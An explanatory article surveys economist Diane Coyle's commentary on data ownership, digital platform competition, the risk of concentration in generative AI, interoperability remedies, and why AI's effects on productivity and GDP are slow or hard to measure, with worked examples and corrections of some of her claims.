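# Diane Coyle's columns on AI, technology companies and the economy

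## Who is Diane Coyle, and what did she argue about data and platforms before ChatGPT?

Diane Coyle is a British economist who studies how countries measure their economies and how digital technology changes them. She moved to the University of Cambridge in 2018 as Bennett Professor of Public Policy. She also writes newspaper commentary, most of it for Project Syndicate, which sells opinion columns to papers around the world. Much of it now concerns artificial intelligence (AI). Her views on AI grew out of older ones about data and platforms, which she had largely settled before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. In this literature, a platform is a business like Facebook or Amazon's marketplace that connects groups of users, such as readers and advertisers, and earns money from the connection.

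### Career and outlets

After completing a doctorate at Harvard in 1985, Coyle spent a year at the UK Treasury, then worked as an economist in the private sector and later as a journalist. She was economics editor of The Independent from 1993 to 2001, and a professor at Manchester from 2014 until she moved to Cambridge. Her first book, *The Weightless World* (1997), already dealt with digital technology. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Professor Diane Coyle*, her work starts from the question of what it means for an economy to improve, and who benefits. That question led her to write books on measurement, including *GDP: A Brief but Affectionate History* (2014), about the standard measure of a country's output, and *The Measure of Progress* (2025).

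Several of her public posts bear directly on the columns. The dates here come from her October 2025 CV at the Bennett School of Public Policy. From 2001 to 2009 she sat on the Competition Commission, which then investigated mergers and markets in the UK. She was a trustee of the BBC, the publicly funded broadcaster, from 2006 to 2015, and was vice-chair of its governing Trust from May 2011 and acting chair from May to October 2014. In 2018 and 2019 she belonged to the Digital Competition Expert Panel, a group led by the American economist Jason Furman that reviewed competition in digital markets for the UK government. She advised the Competition and Markets Authority, the Commission's successor, in 2021–22 and took up the role again for 2023–26. She also sat on the Industrial Strategy Council in 2018–19 and was a member of the separate Industrial Strategy Advisory Council when she updated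 the CV.

The same document discloses ties to companies she criticises. Meta, Facebook's owner, funded a project she led in 2022, and she joined an academic advisory group at Google for 2025–26. Her argument runs counter to these companies' interests. It is closer to the subject of a Gates Foundation grant, which funded a 2024–25 evaluation of digital public infrastructure (shared digital systems for identification, payments and data exchange). She has promoted such systems in her columns.

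She has written for Project Syndicate since 2017, and its *Diane Coyle* page listed 39 commentaries by mid-2024. Her output for the Financial Times is harder to establish. Both the 2025 CV and the Bennett Institute for Public Policy's *Diane Coyle CV* (2020) describe her as a contributor to the paper without naming any articles. Three pieces are identifiable, all from 2018, and only two are mainly about technology. One, which the Bennett Institute announced that July, called for a publicly funded rival to Facebook and Google. The third piece, from August, was about productivity statistics. The paper may have run others, but on this evidence she wrote little about technology there between 2018 and 2025 and developed her argument in Project Syndicate. She has also written for The Times, which published *Will AI solve the UK's growth problem?* (2024), and for Bloomberg, the German business daily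 Handelsblatt and, occasionally, the New York Times.

### How a messaging service comes to dominate

A messaging service becomes more useful to each member when another person joins, and this gain is called the network effect. Ten users can hold 45 different one-to-one conversations, since n users form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Twenty users can hold 190, more than four times as many. The service does not become four times as useful, because most people talk to only a few others. London Business School gives the example of Facebook, which would be pointless for its only member and improves for existing members as others sign up.

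Suppose a competitor launches a better service. The first of the ten friends to switch would have nobody there to talk to, so none of them gains by going first, even though all ten might prefer the new service. In *We don't really know where to attribute welfare in digital markets* (2023), an interview with a German economics journal, Coyle treats this kind of trap as a coordination problem that also occurs well beyond the internet. Shops leave their doors open in winter because each fears losing passing trade if it closes them first. British banks offer free current accounts because none dares to be the first to charge.

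The trap is a barrier to entry for the new messaging service, meaning a cost or obstacle that keeps new competitors out of a market. Writing the software may be cheap, but it is hard to get whole circles of friends to switch at the same time. The established service therefore has market power, which means it can raise prices or lower quality without losing its customers to rivals. If it is free, its quality suffers instead, perhaps through more advertising or more intrusive data collection. Economists say that such a market "tips" when one service gets so far ahead that nearly everyone joins it. Interoperability, the ability of competing services to work together through common technical standards, would weaken the effect because friends could use different services and still write to one another.

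Economists already knew all this in 2018, but competition authorities lacked a way to act on it. In *Practical competition policy tools for digital platforms*, a working paper of March 2018 that the Antitrust Law Journal published the following year, Coyle observed that the theory of platforms went back only to about 2003 and had not produced a consistent framework. She also noted that there was little evidence about how platforms affected consumers. She still thought the authorities urgently needed a way to act, because platforms had spread so quickly since smartphones arrived.

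### Why owning your data would not help much

In 2018 the public argument was about Facebook and personal data. One popular proposal was to give people ownership of their data so that they could take it away from a company that misused it. Coyle had some sympathy with the idea. In her Financial Times column that year, *The digital economy is disrupting our old models*, she recalled her surprise as a student in the United States when a university health centre gave her medical notes to her to keep. On reflection she thought this was entirely proper, because the notes described her own body.

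She then gave two reasons why the remedy fails. First, data about a person are rarely about that person alone. A user's photographs include friends, and a contact list is a record of other people. Second, companies profit from patterns across many records, and once they have extracted the patterns, withdrawing any one record changes nothing. Her example was Strava, a fitness app that published maps of its users' combined running routes. The maps revealed the location of secret American military bases because personnel exercised around the perimeter. If one of a thousand runners at a base withdrew their data, the routes of the other 999 would still show its outline. Nor could that runner charge much for staying, because one route adds almost nothing to the map, even though the combined data are worth a great deal to an advertiser or an enemy.

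In economic terms, Coyle was describing externalities, the effects of one person's choice on people who had no part in it. She also called data a public good, which is slightly loose. In the textbook sense, a public good is one that many people can use at once and that nobody can easily stop them from using. Data meet the first condition but often fail the second. Facebook, for example, excludes outsiders from its data quite effectively. This matters for policy because a company can withhold data that others could use at no loss to the company.

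Ownership claims can also work against the individual. Coyle's example was John Deere, the tractor manufacturer, which argued that it kept its rights over the installed software after selling the machine, so that the farmer was in effect renting an expensive tractor. She did not expect much from simply closing the largest companies either, because network effects are so strong that replacements for Facebook and Google could well emerge before long. She ended the column without proposing a model of her own, and found neither the market nor the state suited to the job.

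By 2020, Coyle and four co-authors had written a report on the value of data, funded by the Nuffield Foundation, a British research charity. In her 2020 Project Syndicate column, *It's now or never for national data strategies*, she drew on the report to press governments to write data policies and regulations immediately. Otherwise, she warned, a small number of big companies would seize the gains.

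*Socializing Data* (2022), an essay in Daedalus, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, gives the fullest version of the argument. Coyle traced the power of the large technology companies to the legal treatment of data as property. Once a user accepts the terms and conditions, the law presumes that the data belong to the company. She also took her objection further than she had in 2018, arguing that people create data by choosing categories, and that their choices reflect social relations. Even an apparently private fact, such as her passing a particular facial recognition camera, becomes useful only when a system compares her face with a police database, and the system's accuracy depends on the other faces in its training data. She took the scarcity of data markets as further evidence. Where companies do sell data, as credit rating agencies do, there are few trades and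 no standard posted prices, because the same data are worth very different amounts to different buyers.

The main rival view accepts that companies take too much and concludes that they should pay users for their data. Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues made this case in 2018 in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, as did the legal scholar Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl in their book *Radical Markets*. They argued that users produce something companies need but receive no wage for it. Payment would spread the gains and give people a reason to supply better data, and users could organise, as workers do, against a dominant buyer. Coyle replied, drawing on the economist Zoë Hitzig and colleagues, that paying for each data point still treats data as an individual possession that one party can transfer to another.

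That answer is stronger against small individual payments than against organised bargaining. A union of users would control a large part of the pool, so threatening to withdraw it would give the union bargaining power that the lone runner lacks. Coyle does not discuss this version in the essay, but she could still reply that union members could sell data that reveal things about people who never joined.

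Coyle was also sceptical of government as an alternative to markets for handling data. She had in mind the "seeing room", a control room full of screens from which ministers and advisers would survey the country, which Dominic Cummings promoted as an adviser to the UK government elected in 2019. Her best objection is that a machine-learning system needs an explicit goal, while democratic politics often works by leaving goals vague. In her example, some people would allocate public housing by need and others by likelihood of paying the rent. Many of the same families would get a home under either rule, so officials can house them without settling the dispute, but somebody programming the decision has to choose how much weight to give each criterion.

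Coyle proposed replacing ownership of data with rights to access and use it for limited, specific purposes. She pointed out that people already observe such limits offline. For example, a lecturer marking an exam does not see the student's address, even though it may be public knowledge. There is no equivalent online, so companies join up too much data, while fear of surveillance blocks uses that would help. Coyle cited the pandemic, when almost all governments adopted Apple and Google's privacy-protecting system for their contact-tracing apps and gave up tracing individuals' contacts. She believed that effective tracing would have allowed milder lockdowns, but did not estimate how much milder. The larger gap in her proposal is that somebody must decide who gets access and for what, and Coyle conceded that legitimate processes for settling the values behind automated decisions do not yet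 exist.

### Competition between business models

Rights of access to data leave open what authorities should do about the companies, which Coyle addressed in two Project Syndicate columns in 2022. In *Is Competition Always Good?*, published in April, she argued that competition drives innovation and spreads it, and that the public had come to hear "competition" as a synonym for big business. She criticized authorities for defending too narrow a kind of competition. They look at prices and are reluctant to judge business models, so whole markets settle on one model.

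In the column, which Daily Maverick republished in full, Coyle argued that a dominant digital firm can charge consumers nothing and carry large losses for years, which makes it hard for a subscription start-up to reach a sustainable size, however good its product. She saw the same pattern in British banking, where free current accounts oblige banks to overcharge for services such as overdrafts, and in price comparison websites, which push energy and telecoms companies to offer low headline prices and charge loyal customers more. She wanted tougher enforcement or regulation to keep several business models alive, and mentioned direct public provision of an alternative as one way to do this. An authority would then have to judge which missing business models customers actually want, since some disappear because people dislike them, and she did not address this difficulty.

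The December column, *The Double Transformation*, came out within weeks of ChatGPT's release but does not mention it. The column discusses two changes, digitalisation and the shift to a carbon-neutral economy. Coyle judged existing methods of competition enforcement "ill-equipped" for winner-takes-all digital markets. She based this on a series of official reports, including the Furman panel's, so she was partly citing her own work. But lawmakers had reached a similar view. She presented the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms, as a direct result of this rethinking.

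The fault she identified lies in how authorities define a market. They commonly ask whether a sole seller could profitably raise its price by 5 or 10%. If too many buyers would switch to another product, that product belongs in the same market. Coyle called this kind of analysis useless when the prices of some technologies are collapsing and new markets are appearing. The test also doesn't work for free services, because raising a price of zero by 10% leaves it at zero. Authorities can ask about a small fall in quality instead, but quality is much harder to measure.

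She also wanted them to rethink data sharing. Competition law usually discourages rivals from exchanging information, and Coyle accepted that there is good reason for this. But shared data can lower barriers to entry in digital markets and cut waste along supply chains. She wrote that competition authorities would have to decide which data companies may share and which they must share, and check that they comply. She did not say what test the authorities should use to decide.

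## Why does she expect generative AI to strengthen a few companies?

Coyle first applied her view of digital markets to ChatGPT about two months after its public release, in her February 2023 Project Syndicate column, *Preempting a Generative AI Monopoly*. The column covers generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or computer code, and focuses on large language models, which learn to write from vast amounts of text. Coyle thought the technology was a major breakthrough that could make companies more productive, but she worried about who would control it.

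### From training costs to "one or two companies"

Coyle called the immense and rapidly growing amount of computing power needed to train and run AI models a substantial barrier to entry. All large AI models rely on cloud computing, which is rented time in other companies' data centres, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate that market. Coyle added that AI services depend on enormous economies of scale, so a company with more customers can serve each of them more cheaply. The cloud companies could also use AI products to increase the market power they already had. If regulators did nothing, she wrote, one or two companies could end up dominating generative AI, "like every digital market before it".

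Her main example was OpenAI, the best-known newcomer in the field, which was already tied to Microsoft, one of the three large cloud companies. Microsoft had earlier invested $1 billion in OpenAI and had just announced a further investment, reportedly worth $10 billion. OpenAI was then valued at $29 billion.

Later findings have supported her premise about the cloud. She mentioned an inquiry by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, which later referred the matter to the Competition and Markets Authority. In July 2025 the authority's inquiry group concluded that Amazon and Microsoft each had significant market power in UK cloud services. Coyle was one of the authority's advisers at the time.

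Her argument supports a market of one or two companies less well than a market of a few, since cloud computing is also a digital market and by her own account three companies share it. She was also unsure what governments should do, because developers had begun to release models that anyone could download and run. If such models were good enough, she thought, the market might stay competitive by itself. Her example was Stable Diffusion, which she listed among the language models although it generates images. She still ended the column by calling for a public alternative to the commercial models.

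"Open-weight" is usually a more accurate term for such models than "open source", the common term that Coyle used, because the trained parameters are available but the data and methods behind them often are not. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none disclosed as much about its training data as the standard definition of open source requires.

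### What happened to Firefox

Coyle wrote that Mozilla's Firefox had taken market share from Google's Chrome, and Android from Apple's iOS, as examples of open software weakening a dominant product. The order of events in the browser example is wrong. Mozilla released Firefox in 2004, when nearly everyone used Microsoft's Internet Explorer, and Chrome did not appear until 2008. Firefox took roughly 30% of the market from Internet Explorer, then lost most of that to Chrome, which was the most widely used browser by 2012.

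With the names corrected, the story supports both of her scenarios. A free, open browser broke Microsoft's hold on the browser market. But the eventual winner was Google, another very large company, which could advertise its Chrome browser on the world's most popular search page. Chrome is built mostly on open-source code.

Android took share from iOS, as she wrote, but Google owns Android. Giving the software to phone makers helped Google keep its search engine in front of users, and in 2018 the European Commission fined the company for the conditions it attached to the software. Open software can therefore weaken one dominant company while strengthening another.

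Something similar has happened in AI. The research firm SemiAnalysis calls Llama 2, which Meta released in summer 2023, the first open model to come close to the most advanced models. In December 2026 the leading American open-weight model came from Amazon. Mozilla, which has an interest in the comparison, also likens today's open models to its own fight against a company that "tried to own the front door to the web".

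### Bundling, and regulators who know too little

By August 2023 Coyle was more pessimistic about open models. In *Unlocking AI's Potential for Everyone* she wrote that "deep pockets matter." She acknowledged an internal memo by a Google engineer, who argued that open models let anyone compete, but cited a paper that found the large companies' paid services better on most criteria. The leading models were also still improving as companies spent more on them.

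She now put more weight on bundling, which means supplying one product together with another that the customer already uses. A company whose office software has millions of users can offer its own AI model to all of them at once, while a rival with a better model has to persuade them one by one.

Coyle doubted that regulators could keep up. Most decision-makers did not understand AI well enough to write sensible rules, and those who did tended to have narrow expertise. The companies would always know more than their regulators. She expected responses to individual problems to be inadequate, shaped by lobbying or bitterly disputed. In Canada, for instance, Meta had blocked links to news after the government required platforms to pay publishers.

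Eric Posner, who had earlier proposed paying users for their data, was even more pessimistic. He called a future of unprecedented economic concentration "all but inevitable" in a passage that Project Syndicate's *Preventing Big AI* presented alongside Coyle's. Coyle thought policy could still prevent such concentration.

Coyle's remedy was to regulate by general principle. Some countries already require news broadcasters to be accurate and impartial, and many experts wanted a similar "duty of care" for technology companies, which would oblige them to lean towards caution and reduce harm. Regulators can write such a principle without predicting the next product, but the gap in knowledge is still a problem when they enforce it. If a company objects that opening its software to rivals would endanger customers' data, the regulator has to judge whether that is true. Coyle conceded only that enforcement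 "can be challenging".

She chose interoperability as the principle for competition. People can phone friends who use a different provider because the companies follow common technical standards, and a bank card works in another bank's cash machine, sometimes for a fee. She argued that digital platforms mostly lack interoperability because their owners designed them to lock users in. She pointed out that large technology companies have little trouble connecting their systems to those of businesses they buy.

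She wrote that interoperability probably could not apply to the models themselves, since even their creators do not understand how they work inside. This is a weak reason, because telephone companies do not need to understand each other's equipment, only to agree on the signals that pass between them. Language models are unusually easy to exchange because they take in and return text. Their behaviour is harder to standardise, since instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another. In any case, she wanted the principle to cover the connections between models and other services, such as cloud platforms, where bundling happens.

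### Using Google's model in Microsoft's software

Coyle wrote, for example, that if she subscribed to Microsoft 365, which includes Word and Excel, she should be able to use it with Google's PaLM 2 model, without also having to use Microsoft's Copilot assistant or OpenAI's GPT-4.

Copilot is built into Word, so it can work on a document directly and draw on the subscriber's other files. Pasting text into Google's chatbot in another window is a poor substitute. For Google to have an equal chance, Microsoft would have to give Google's model the same access to documents and files as Copilot. It would also have to sell the package without Copilot at a lower price, or anyone who preferred Google would pay for two assistants. Someone would then have to decide what Microsoft may charge for access and who is liable if documents leak, questions Coyle left open.

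She believed that the courts had already established the principle in two rulings against Microsoft, the American one of 2001 on its bundling of Internet Explorer and the European one of 2007 on its bundling of Windows Media Player. The American case supports her view less than she suggests. A trial judge found in 2000 that Microsoft had illegally tied its browser to Windows, but in June 2001 the federal appeals court in Washington set that finding aside. It held that the judge should have weighed the benefits of combining the products against the harm, and sent the question back to the lower court. The government then dropped the tying claim.

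The appeals court upheld the finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly. The illegal acts it identified included mixing Internet Explorer's code with Windows code and leaving the browser off the list of programs that users could remove. The judges condemned these ways of bundling but did not rule that bundling itself was illegal.

The European ruling is closer to her description. The EU's Court of First Instance upheld the European Commission's 2004 decision that Microsoft had abused its dominance by tying its media player to Windows. Microsoft had to offer a version of Windows without the player, but it could charge the same price and sold very few copies, so the remedy achieved little. A better precedent for Coyle is a part of the judgment she did not mention, which confirmed that Microsoft must give makers of rival server software the technical information they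 needed to make it work with Windows. This is interoperability in her sense.

Both cases also depended on the dominance of Windows on personal computers, and an authority would have to show something comparable for office software. The Commission has since come close to testing this. In September 2025 it accepted binding commitments from Microsoft to sell its office packages at a lower price without Teams, its chat and meetings program, and to let competing services work with them. Slack, a rival service, had complained more than five years earlier, and a remedy that slow would be of little use to an AI company whose model is out of date within months.

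Microsoft, meanwhile, has opened its office software to other companies' models without a court order. buckleyPLANET's *Grok Bot versus Claude* (2026) describes a menu in Copilot for Word, Excel and PowerPoint that offers GPT, Anthropic's Claude and, for some customers since September 2026, Grok, from Elon Musk's AI company. Constantin's *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December* (2026) reports that Microsoft was due to switch Claude on by default for British users on that date. In the European Union, Claude was still off by default in November. Charles Lamanna, who runs Copilot at Microsoft, wrote in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) that each customer's administrators decide who can use it.

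This is much of what Coyle wanted, but Microsoft still decides which models customers can choose from, and it does not offer Gemini, the successor to the Google model in her example. Google competes with Microsoft in office software as well as in AI and could win the customer's whole subscription, so Microsoft has the least reason to include Google's model.

### Scale without network effects

In an October 2024 interview with Project Syndicate, *Diane Coyle Says More…*, Coyle changed the basis of her argument. She said generative AI "doesn't have the powerful network effects of other digital markets". The barrier to entry, she said, was the enormous and apparently still growing scale needed to train large models. She also pointed out that technology companies own successive stages of production, from data centres to apps, and invest in one another.

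If ten friends use the same messaging service, it is hard for one of them to leave while the other nine stay. That person can switch from ChatGPT to Claude more easily, because the new chatbot works just as well without the other nine. Some ties remain, since a chatbot may remember a user's earlier conversations and a company may have built its software around one model, but each customer can leave without the others.

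High fixed costs limit the number of competitors in a different way. Suppose a company has to spend $10 billion a year on research and training to stay at the frontier. With 100 million customers that comes to $100 each, and with 10 million it comes to $1,000, so a small company struggles to match a large one's price. But if customers together pay $60 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, the market has room for six companies. That number rises with demand and falls if the cost of staying at the frontier grows faster than demand. Few companies survive in such a market, but there is no particular reason to expect only one or two. Her 2023 forecast of one or two was based on the history of digital markets, many of which tipped because of network effects, so her later view weakens it.

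Coyle had also become more hopeful about regulators. In 2022 she had called the authorities ill-equipped, but now she described them as "increasingly well equipped", though she was unsure whether tougher enforcement would last or do much to open up digital markets.

### The market in late 2026

Her forecast of one or two dominant companies has not come true. OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which was a large technology company when she wrote, lead the field alongside Google. Open-weight models follow close behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by taking an open model's score on a common index and finding when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

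Most other estimates are slightly larger. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably more reliable. Raschka also notes that companies may reach a given score earlier with models they have not released.

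Open models limit the market power of the leading companies even if they lag eight months behind. A company that raises the price of a routine service, such as summarising documents, will soon have to compete with a downloadable model that can do the same job. Mozilla estimated in September that the best open model scored three points below the closed leader on one widely used index, at 60% of the price. But the leaders can charge most for the hardest work. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, says the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open ones in "perpetual catch-up".

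Evidence on compute complicates her account of the barrier. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, about how AI companies might limit the speed of their own progress. According to a summary of his evidence by the Chinese technology site 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in what models can do, and Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations each.

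If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, they would cost roughly $140 million. Most start-ups could not afford that, but many companies and most rich countries' governments could.

But the final training run is only part of the expense. According to 机器之心, Kaplan still ranks compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. A company that wants to lead has to pay for many failed experiments that a company matching the previous best model can skip. This would explain why so many developers stay close to the frontier while so few are at it. Coyle was right that scale keeps companies out, but the scale of the whole research programme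 matters most.

The largest companies have far more money to spend on AI than anyone else. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta each planned more than $100 billion of capital spending for 2026, much of it on data centres. Much of what they build serves other AI developers. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025.

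The newer companies also depend on the older ones for capital and data centres. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft kept a stake of about 27%, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024, to be paid in stages. xAI, now part of Musk's SpaceX, built its own giant data centres, but few founders can raise as much money as he can.

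Open-weight models do not remove this dependence. According to Raschka's catalogue, Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 1.1 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has, so most businesses that want to use such a model will rent the machines. A customer who switches from ChatGPT to Ergo on Amazon's cloud pays Amazon instead of OpenAI.

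## Does she think AI will raise economic growth, and how could anyone tell?

Coyle expects AI to change the economy profoundly but doubts that it will soon raise growth. Her first reason was the record of earlier digital technology. Smartphones, fast mobile networks and cloud computing had transformed daily life, yet productivity (output per hour worked) had grown very slowly in most rich countries since the mid-2000s. In an April 2023 column, which Social Europe published as *The promise and peril of generative AI*, she rejected the idea that these tools were useless, since so many people and companies had adopted them. She thought it took time to learn how to use them, and that only a small minority of American and British companies had done so.

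She cited the economist James Bessen, who argues that complex software favours the largest companies because only they have the money and know-how to use it well. National growth therefore depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first users to the rest of the economy. If companies that produce a tenth of a country's output become 20% more productive, national productivity rises by only about 2%.

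She did not think wider adoption of AI would be enough either. She argued that the longest productivity booms of the past 200 years came from changes in how companies produced things. Examples include interchangeable parts in the 19th century, Ford's assembly line in the early 20th and, later, just-in-time delivery, which freed factories from holding large stocks of parts. By this standard, a company gains little from using AI to write the minutes of its meetings, but may gain a lot from reorganising its work so that it needs fewer meetings.

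### Growth forecasts in 2024

In *AI is not a silver bullet*, written for the Korea Business Herald in May 2024, Coyle started from an International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast that world growth at the end of the decade would be one percentage point below its rate before the 2008 financial crisis. She gave the earlier rate as 2.8%, but that was the IMF's projection for 2030, and the earlier average was 3.8%. From her figure, she calculated that average incomes would take about 40 years to double instead of 25. With the IMF's figures, world output would take about 25 years to double instead of 19, which is still a large loss.

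The IMF thought AI could raise productivity growth, though not by enough to close the gap. Coyle wanted governments to concentrate on moving workers and capital from weak companies to strong ones. She cited research in which poor allocation accounts for about half of the recent slowdown in total factor productivity, which compares output with capital and materials as well as labour. She proposed familiar remedies, such as letting failing companies close, opening trade, improving access to finance and enforcing competition law.

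Coyle was more direct in her August 2024 column, *Will the AI Revolution Lead to Greater Prosperity?*, where she saw "little reason to expect" AI to boost GDP growth significantly in the short or medium term. She gave no growth figure and did not say how long the medium term lasts, so it is hard to tell what would prove her wrong. As historical evidence, she noted that economists still struggle to measure how much steam power and railways added to growth, although nobody doubts that they transformed Britain. The printing press helped bring about mass literacy and the Enlightenment, but also a series of religious wars. Coyle thought the social and political upheaval from AI might likewise outweigh its direct economic effect.

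In September she wrote about Britain in The Times. According to the Bennett Institute for Public Policy, she compared trend productivity growth of 1.5% a year with the 2.5% of the years before the financial crisis. Over 20 years, the lower rate raises output per hour by 35% and the higher one by 64%, which is why she thought a return to 2.5% would transform the public finances. Even 1.5% was generous, since UK output per hour had grown by roughly half a percent a year since the crisis. That November, the Bennett School of Public Policy gave a timescale for her doubts in the title of a podcast summary, *Why is AI-driven productivity a decade away in the UK* (2024).

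### The time tax

A company can also raise its measured productivity by making customers do work its employees used to do. Coyle described this in a June 2024 column, which The Times Kuwait ran as *Digital Economy's Growing Time Tax*. She calls the unpaid time customers spend on this work a time tax. Her examples include scanning groceries, filing tax returns with software and searching for an answer that a company's chatbot cannot give.

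Suppose a shop sells 1,000 baskets of groceries using 10 hours of cashiers' work, then installs self-checkout machines and needs only 4 hours. Baskets per paid hour rise from 100 to 250. But if each customer spends an extra minute scanning, that adds almost 17 unpaid hours. The total rises from 10 hours to about 21, so productivity roughly halves when customers' extra time is counted.

The result depends heavily on that minute. The shop saved 6 paid hours, or about 22 seconds per basket, so total time falls if the machines add less than that to each customer's time. Coyle accepted that self-checkout might shorten queues and save customers time. She also asked whether shops with the machines charged lower prices, because otherwise the savings go to the owners.

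As a remedy, Coyle proposed a measure called GDP-H, which would count activity in the unpaid economy. It would accompany GDP-B, promoted by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, which counts the benefits of free digital services such as search and email. The American and British statistical offices already publish occasional figures on household production, but Coyle complained that politicians and journalists ignore them.

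GDP-H alone would not reveal the time tax, because statisticians usually value unpaid work at the wage of someone paid to do the same job. At $15 an hour, the customers' scanning would add $250 to GDP-H, even though they take home the same groceries. To see that they are worse off, a statistician would also need to know how many hours they spent. In a March 2025 article for Bloomberg, *Why is it so hard to measure AI's effects on productivity?*, Coyle moved towards counting hours directly. She wrote that time spent, "how much and by whom", was a more useful measure of AI's impact, because most productivity improvements in history let workers do things faster.

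Coyle overstated her case when she wrote that there was little evidence of digital technologies benefiting consumers. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, cites one study that found large consumer gains from online shopping and another that found large gains to households from good internet access. Coyle's example of a real domestic breakthrough is the washing machine, which saved hours of scrubbing. Online shopping similarly saves trips to the shops.

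### Why GDP shows change late

In her October 2025 column *Measuring AI's economic impact*, Coyle called GDP growth at best a lagging indicator of structural change. Steam power and electricity took decades to show up in official statistics. She left open the possibility of a boom, noting that digital technology had nearly doubled US productivity growth, to 2.5%, in the late 1990s, and that some studies projected a similar effect from AI. But existing statistics captured even the older digital economy poorly, as she had argued in her book *The Measure of Progress*, and basic facts about AI were missing, such as which companies used it and what for.

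She and her Cambridge colleague John Lourenze Poquiz explained the problem in more detail in *Making AI Count* (2025), a draft chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation. The problem arises partly because most people pay nothing for AI. Coyle and Poquiz cite figures of about 15.5 million subscribers to ChatGPT's standard paid service and 400 million weekly users, so roughly 96% of users bought nothing that GDP could count as their consumption.

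Changes in how companies work are even harder to see. Official tables record what each industry buys from the others. Coyle and Poquiz point out that if such tables had existed during the Industrial Revolution, they would have shown more steam engines going into cotton production and more cotton coming out, but not the factory system. To see that, an economist would have needed to count factories and urban textile workers.

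Measured output can fall in the short run even while people become better off. Suppose 1,000 patients would each have paid $100 for an appointment, and a free chatbot now gives them equally good advice. Recorded spending on medicine falls by $100,000. The patients will probably spend the money on something else in time, and Coyle and Poquiz accept that total output may eventually rise.

They want statistical agencies to collect:

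- what AI services companies buy, and how intensively they use them, since surveys that put AI use among British companies at about 20% mostly recorded only whether they had adopted it;
- which tasks workers do and how long each takes, because a journalist who stops drafting articles and starts checking AI drafts keeps the same job title;
- how people use their time at home;
- how much electricity data centres consume, as a rough guide to how much AI people are using.

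Of these, time use would do the most to settle the question. GDP could grow slowly because AI achieves little, or because it achieves a great deal that GDP misses. A fall in the hours needed for the same work would point to the second explanation. Electricity use can't distinguish between them, since a useless query may consume as much power as a valuable one. Companies own much of the best information on time use, and Coyle and Poquiz hope they will share it with statistical agencies under agreements that protect privacy.

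Coyle still considers productivity a useful measure. In *How quickly will artificial intelligence reshape the US job market?*, a May 2026 Bloomberg Businessweek article, she called it the measure most closely related to rising living standards.

### Why electricity is only 2% of the economy

Coyle's latest argument would hold even with perfect statistics. *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'*, which the Bennett School published in December 2026, is an edited version of her opening remarks at a debate. She argued that a transformative technology becomes so cheap that it almost disappears from the economy. Between the mid-19th and late 20th centuries, the labour needed to pay for an hour of good reading light fell from three hours to under half a second. Electricity generation is now about 2% of UK GDP and printing 0.5%. Modern life depends on both, but they no longer drive growth.

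A sector's share of spending is its price times the quantity people buy, divided by total spending. If the price of light halves and people use 50% more of it, they spend a quarter less on light. The sector's contribution to growth is roughly its share multiplied by its own growth rate. A sector growing at 20% a year adds 2 percentage points to national growth if it makes up 10% of the economy, but only 0.4 points if it makes up 2%. Farming's share has already shrunk in this way, and Harford (2025) notes in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* that another doubling of agricultural productivity would barely register in GDP.

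This calculation leaves out what other industries do with the technology. Electric motors made factories more productive, and the gain appeared in the output of manufacturers, not power stations. So AI companies could shrink as a share of the economy while AI still caused most economic growth. Coyle partly allows for this. She writes that AI might greatly speed up discovery in health, materials and energy, and that AI's effect on growth will depend on how much people value the discoveries.

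She predicted that value would move to human relationships. If machines can produce almost unlimited text and images for almost nothing, people may pay more for handmade things, and companies will depend more on the trust of their workers, suppliers and customers. The essay links to her October 2026 working paper, *The business of business is relationships*, which distinguishes knowledge that a company can write down and sell from knowledge that exists only in its relationships. She expects the second kind to keep giving companies a competitive advantage as they adopt AI. Even if she is right about which companies will succeed, that would not show that consumers will spend more of their income on human contact, as her growth argument requires.

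### If AI could do nearly all work

AI that could do nearly all work, including research, might leave no slow sector to hold growth back, whereas electricity and printing left most work to people. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas explain this using a textbook model. Normally, each extra machine adds less than the one before because there are only so many workers to use it. If machines can replace the workers, that limit disappears and the economy can grow as fast as it can build machines. Research by AI would also improve the machines.

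Coyle answers that people will always want some things from other people. If she is right, slow-growing human services will survive and take a growing share of spending, but it may be a while before they account for most of it. Suppose goods and services made by AI account for 80% of spending and their output grows by 30% a year, while human services make up the other 20% and grow by 1%. The economy then grows by about 24% a year. As the AI products get cheaper, their share of spending falls, and by the time it reaches 20%, growth has slowed to about 7%.

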